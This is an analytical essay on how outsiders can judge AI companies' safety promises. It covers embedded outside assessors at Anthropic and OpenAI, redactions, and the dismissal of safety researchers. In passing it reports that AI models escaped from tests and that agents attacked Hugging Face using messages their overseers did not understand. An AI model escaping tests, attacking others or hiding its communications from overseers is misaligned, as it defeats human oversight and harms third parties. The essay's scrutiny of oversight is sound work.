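Europe's code partly restores the pledge to pause that companies have been dropping. Signatories agree to define measurable levels of risk and to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Each company still has wide discretion to decide what is acceptable, but it must justify its decision to a regulator that can fine it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all accepted these terms, although each has weakened or dropped its own pledge to pause. Meta also weakened or dropped its pledge, and it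 refused to sign the code.

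## How should an outsider judge a commitment made after a lawsuit or scandal?

Few broken promises reach a court, so customers, journalists and legislators mostly have to judge a company's new commitment for themselves. Seven questions cover most of what an outsider can find out, roughly in the order the evidence appears, from the history behind the promise to the company's conduct years later.

| Question | What to look at | A good answer | A bad answer |
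|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Did pressure force the change? | Earlier plans, dates, court papers | The company was already working on it, or openly credits the pressure | It fought the change until it settled, then called it a long-held value |
| 2. Does it go beyond what anyone demanded? | The demand or settlement, set beside the announcement | It adds something that a careless company would find expensive | It adds a conference or an ethics page |
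| 3. Is it specific enough for the company to break? | The exact wording | A stranger could describe a breach | Almost any conduct would satisfy it |
| 4. Who can check it? | Access, and the right to publish | Outsiders examine the conduct itself and report what they find | Outsiders read the company's description of its conduct |
| 5. Who can punish a breach? | Orders, contracts, statutes | Someone who can quickly take away something the company needs | Only the company |
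| 6. What did the company do with its last promise? | Old versions of policies, earlier orders | It kept the promise | It broke the promise without telling anyone |
| 7. Has it kept this one after it became costly or attention faded? | Conduct after the case ends | It bore a visible cost | It reinterpreted the promise at the first expensive moment |

An outsider should give the most weight to who can check whether the company keeps its commitment and who can punish it for failing, because the nuclear and garment reforms that lasted were strong on both. A commitment that is strong on both is worth relying on even if a court wrote all of it.

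Court papers are the best evidence of whether pressure forced a change, because they record what the company wanted before it gave way. Facebook's lawyers argued for years that its face recognition had injured nobody. An outsider learns more about the 2021 shutdown from those arguments than from Meta's announcement.

An outsider can test whether a promise is specific enough by trying to write the news story that would report a breach. For Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors, one sentence would do, saying that a tester using a 15-year-old's account held a long conversation with a character. Nobody could write such a story about OpenAI's undertaking to "continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to teenagers.

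Whether the company kept its last promise matters because factories with poor records were much less likely to follow through on new pledges. A company that openly withdrew its last promise falls somewhere between one that kept it and one that broke it.

An outsider needs to schedule a later check to answer the last question, since nobody announces that attention has faded. Good times for it are the first product launch that the promise delays, the end of the lawsuit, and the arrival of a new chief executive.

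### Two sets of outside assessors

Anthropic and OpenAI let outside assessors into their companies in the autumn of 2026, after their models had escaped from tests. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". On 16 November, the day California sued it, OpenAI named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and Transluce and Goodfire, which develop ways of examining how models work.

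The information on some of Anthropic's terms comes from press accounts. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes METR's access and Anthropic's power to require redactions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six METR staff; also SecureBio and Accenture | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce, Goodfire |
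| Access and scope | Internal tools, company equipment and workspace | Whatever scope OpenAI agrees with each assessor |
| Right to publish | METR publishes; Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently; OpenAI can ask for a delay |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Who can end it | Anthropic | OpenAI |

On paper, OpenAI has more assessors, and Anthropic gives its main one broader access.

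#### Did pressure force it, and does it go further than anyone asked?

Both companies were under strong pressure. On 4 September, the chair of the science committee asked the British AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the attack on Hugging Face (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The FTC demanded documents from both companies on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement.

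That last date looks less damning beside earlier ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised embedded evaluators in September. METR's staff had started work inside the company on 12 August, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Both companies had also dealt with METR for years. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists past evaluations beginning with GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models and the models' raw written reasoning.

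So the July incidents probably expanded and sped up something both companies were already trying. OpenAI's timing is more suspicious, because its spokesperson could point to new safety measures on the day of the lawsuit. But it could hardly have negotiated with four organisations in a day. In early October, three safety researchers it had just dismissed were already urging it to keep a promise to admit outside monitors.

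Nobody had demanded assessors with the same access as employees. California's SB 53 doesn't require assessors at all. Anthropic had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but by its own account the signatories pledged only to partner with independent auditors or evaluators, which a company could do without giving them that access.

The access also carries a risk for Anthropic, because METR had already criticised it in public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR found that the report's evidence did not adequately support this argument. The report relied on a staff survey that METR thought showed little, and its summary had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, because of other evidence that had appeared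 since the model's release. Anthropic gave METR a desk after this criticism, which is some evidence of good faith, because a company that expected its claims to fail under inspection would have been less likely to do so.

#### Is it specific enough to break?

Outsiders could tell if Anthropic broke some parts of its arrangement with METR. If METR's staff lost their access, or Anthropic blocked a report, METR could say so. The term "employee-like" is vaguer, since employees of the same company can see very different things. In his September essay, Amodei gave embedded evaluators the broad job of verifying that a company keeps its safety commitments, reporting incidents, and assessing both how it trains models and the finished product. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic admitted that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they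 should report it.

OpenAI's version depends on the scope it agrees with each assessor. An assessor whose scope covers only finished models could fulfil its agreement without ever seeing the kind of internal experiment that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Apollo Research's page, *Scheming research*, lists a 9 July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception and sabotage. METR had published an evaluation of the same model on 26 June. Both were examining the model, and neither had the job of supervising how OpenAI ran its tests, which were going wrong in the same weeks.

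#### Who checks the checkers?

METR published its first long report from inside Anthropic on 5 November. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR had held about 15 interviews with staff and studied internal data on computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

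METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a warning that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could still disclose that evidence had been redacted, say whether its findings depended on that evidence, and state its main conclusions. Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help other developers speed up.

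That is a respectable reason, because if faster AI development is the danger, a public recipe for it would make things worse. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another reader might well interpret it differently, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. The spring pilot had gone better, with METR reporting that no redaction at any of the four companies had mattered to its conclusions except where it said so. The subject probably explains much of the difference, because the speed of a company's research is a more valuable secret than its models' misbehaviour.

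An evaluator who ran a long risk exercise across several AI companies complains in *total research transparency would be nice* that evaluators must justify in advance every piece of information they want to publish. That burden should fall on the company being checked, which under a stricter arrangement would have to justify each redaction to someone else.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, also requested the unredacted report in late November. Anthropic refused on 4 December. Its head for the UK and Ireland accepted in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026) that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work", and called this a trade-off under continuing review. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. That would address most of Anthropic's stated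 worry, since the committee would not publish the details that might help a competitor. Anthropic would need another reason to refuse again, such as a fear of leaks.

Even with the redactions, METR's access revealed something outsiders could not have found. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR read the private version, in which Anthropic was less sure and called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private numbers that one indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was narrowly accurate, but it would have given most readers the wrong impression.

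METR's independence is a separate problem. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it isn't one, because METR is too close to the company, is too small, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. As evidence of closeness, Gyges cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties would probably have to decline the audit.

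METR's defence is that it takes no payment for this work, though it accepts access and free use of models. The May review also suggests that friendly relations don't stop it from criticising. Its weaker point is that it depends on access, which companies can withdraw, and an evaluator who knows this may soften its wording without being asked. From August to October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at Anthropic, which is few for a company of that size.

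The consulting firm Accenture raises a more direct question about money, because Anthropic pays it for evaluation. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic's own criteria say that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is far too big to depend on one client, but it also makes its money helping businesses adopt AI. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic openly said pooled or government funding would be better than the present arrangement.

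#### Who can punish a breach?

Hardly anyone outside an AI company can make it keep such a commitment. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank supervisor reports to an agency that can give the bank orders, while METR reports to the public. METR can publish its findings, or leave and explain why. Either would embarrass a company that had just listed its shares, which is a greater risk than Google took when it dropped its weapons pledge, but neither would stop a release.

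SB 53 might make these arrangements slightly more binding, since it requires a large developer to follow its own safety framework. If Anthropic and OpenAI wrote the arrangements into their frameworks in detail, they would have to publicly justify dropping them. An outsider can check whether the frameworks include them.

#### What happened to earlier promises?

Both companies have a record of outside testing, but a company that picks its own assessors can also leave one out. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given METR, Apollo Research and others early versions of its o3 model as well as the candidates for release. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute in September 2026, the same month Amodei promised embedded evaluators.

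Anthropic openly withdrew its pledge to pause, and California accuses OpenAI of withholding information that the company's 2025 agreement was meant to make easier to get. Neither record justifies relying on goodwill alone. Outsiders won't know until 2027 at the earliest whether either company will keep its assessors after a finding that costs it money. For OpenAI, the most informative time to check will be when California's lawsuit ends.

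### Can staff talk freely to an assessor?

An assessor who can't read every file has to ask people, and their answers depend on what they think will happen to them. On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, later named as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

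Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) quotes an OpenAI statement that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust the company's work required. On 9 October OpenAI added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what information the researchers had shared.

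The researchers give a different account in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said that he was told he was fired over how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details before sharing material, according to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. He believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

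Both accounts could be largely true. A person can break a genuine confidentiality rule while doing an assigned job, especially if the job is new and the rule predates it. The text of the rule, the material that was shared, and OpenAI's treatment of people who mishandled information unrelated to safety would help to decide between the accounts, but none of this evidence is public. One fact in OpenAI's favour is that six weeks later it gave METR a place inside the company, which it would hardly have done if it had objected to METR's scrutiny.

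The effect on colleagues doesn't depend on who is right about the dismissals. The researchers said they feared that the way they were dismissed had discouraged open disagreement about safety. An engineer who has watched three people lose their jobs, and can't tell what was allowed, will probably say less to the next assessor. SB 53 protects staff who report certain violations to the attorney general, but speaking to a private assessor isn't such a report.

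OpenAI could repair much of this without conceding anything about the dismissals. It could publish a rule that staff may answer any question from an embedded assessor, and protect its secrets at the redaction stage, where it already has the power it needs. Outsiders should ask Anthropic for the same rule, because its promise that embedded evaluators can speak directly to employees does not quite guarantee that employees can speak freely to them.

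### Three weaknesses in the list

Outsiders have limited evidence about AI companies, and more about some than others. Much of what is publicly known about OpenAI comes from lawsuits in which its directors testified and its messages became evidence. A company that nobody has sued will look better on the first and sixth questions, mainly because its files remain closed. It makes sense to leave a question blank when there is no evidence and to avoid ranking companies by their number of blanks. A blank can also show what evidence to ask for.

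A company can also make a trivial promise look credible by wording it precisely, hiring an outside body to verify it and keeping it for years. The chemical industry's outside certification had most of these features but no measurable effect on accidents or emissions. So it helps to ask what the promise would have prevented if it had been in force before the scandal.

Embedded assessors would have improved the odds of stopping the attack, but nobody can say by how much. OpenAI's own team did not understand the agents' messages in May, and an assessor reading the same logs might have missed their meaning too. When staff let the tests continue in late June, an assessor with no stake in the schedule might have argued for stopping them, but could not have ordered it.

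The third and most serious weakness is the list's effect on companies. Suppose a reform costs a company $10 million and brings goodwill worth $15 million, so the company reforms. If the public dismisses every reform that follows a lawsuit, the goodwill is worth nothing, and the company does better to keep its money and fight the case. Blanket distrust also discourages candour. Character.AI mentioned the questions it had received from regulators, and Facebook's privacy chief credited the FTC's settlement. If a company loses credit for admitting to pressure, the next one will not mention it, which is the behaviour that critics of laundering dislike.

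The objection to blanket distrust is sound, but the same arithmetic leaves room for doubt. The public could withhold almost a third of that $15 million and the company would still reform. The company needs a reward for changing its conduct, but people don't have to believe it changed out of conscience.

### Credit for conduct, without credit for motive

Outsiders can therefore keep two records. The first covers what the company does. The company earns credit as soon as someone verifies a change, whatever caused it, and loses credit if the change stops. METR is inside Anthropic and has published a report that Anthropic might have preferred to word differently. Anthropic deserves credit for that now, and would deserve the same credit if a court had ordered it.

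The second account records why the company acted, and it should grow much more slowly. As in the worked example with Bayes' rule, an act is evidence of a sincere motive only if an indifferent company would have been less likely to do it. Announcing assessors during an investigation adds little. Keeping them after they delay a profitable model would add a good deal, as would giving a parliamentary committee an embarrassing document that the law doesn't require the company to disclose.

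Outsiders should also give credit only for the conduct that earned it. Legitimacy tends to spread, so a company that has let in assessors may find people readier to believe what it says about teenagers or military contracts, which METR has not examined. Journalists can limit this by reporting what a company did without assuming why. They could write "After its models attacked another company, OpenAI admitted four outside assessors, whose reports it can redact" rather than "OpenAI, committed to openness, has invited independent scrutiny", which credits the company with a motive that nobody has checked.
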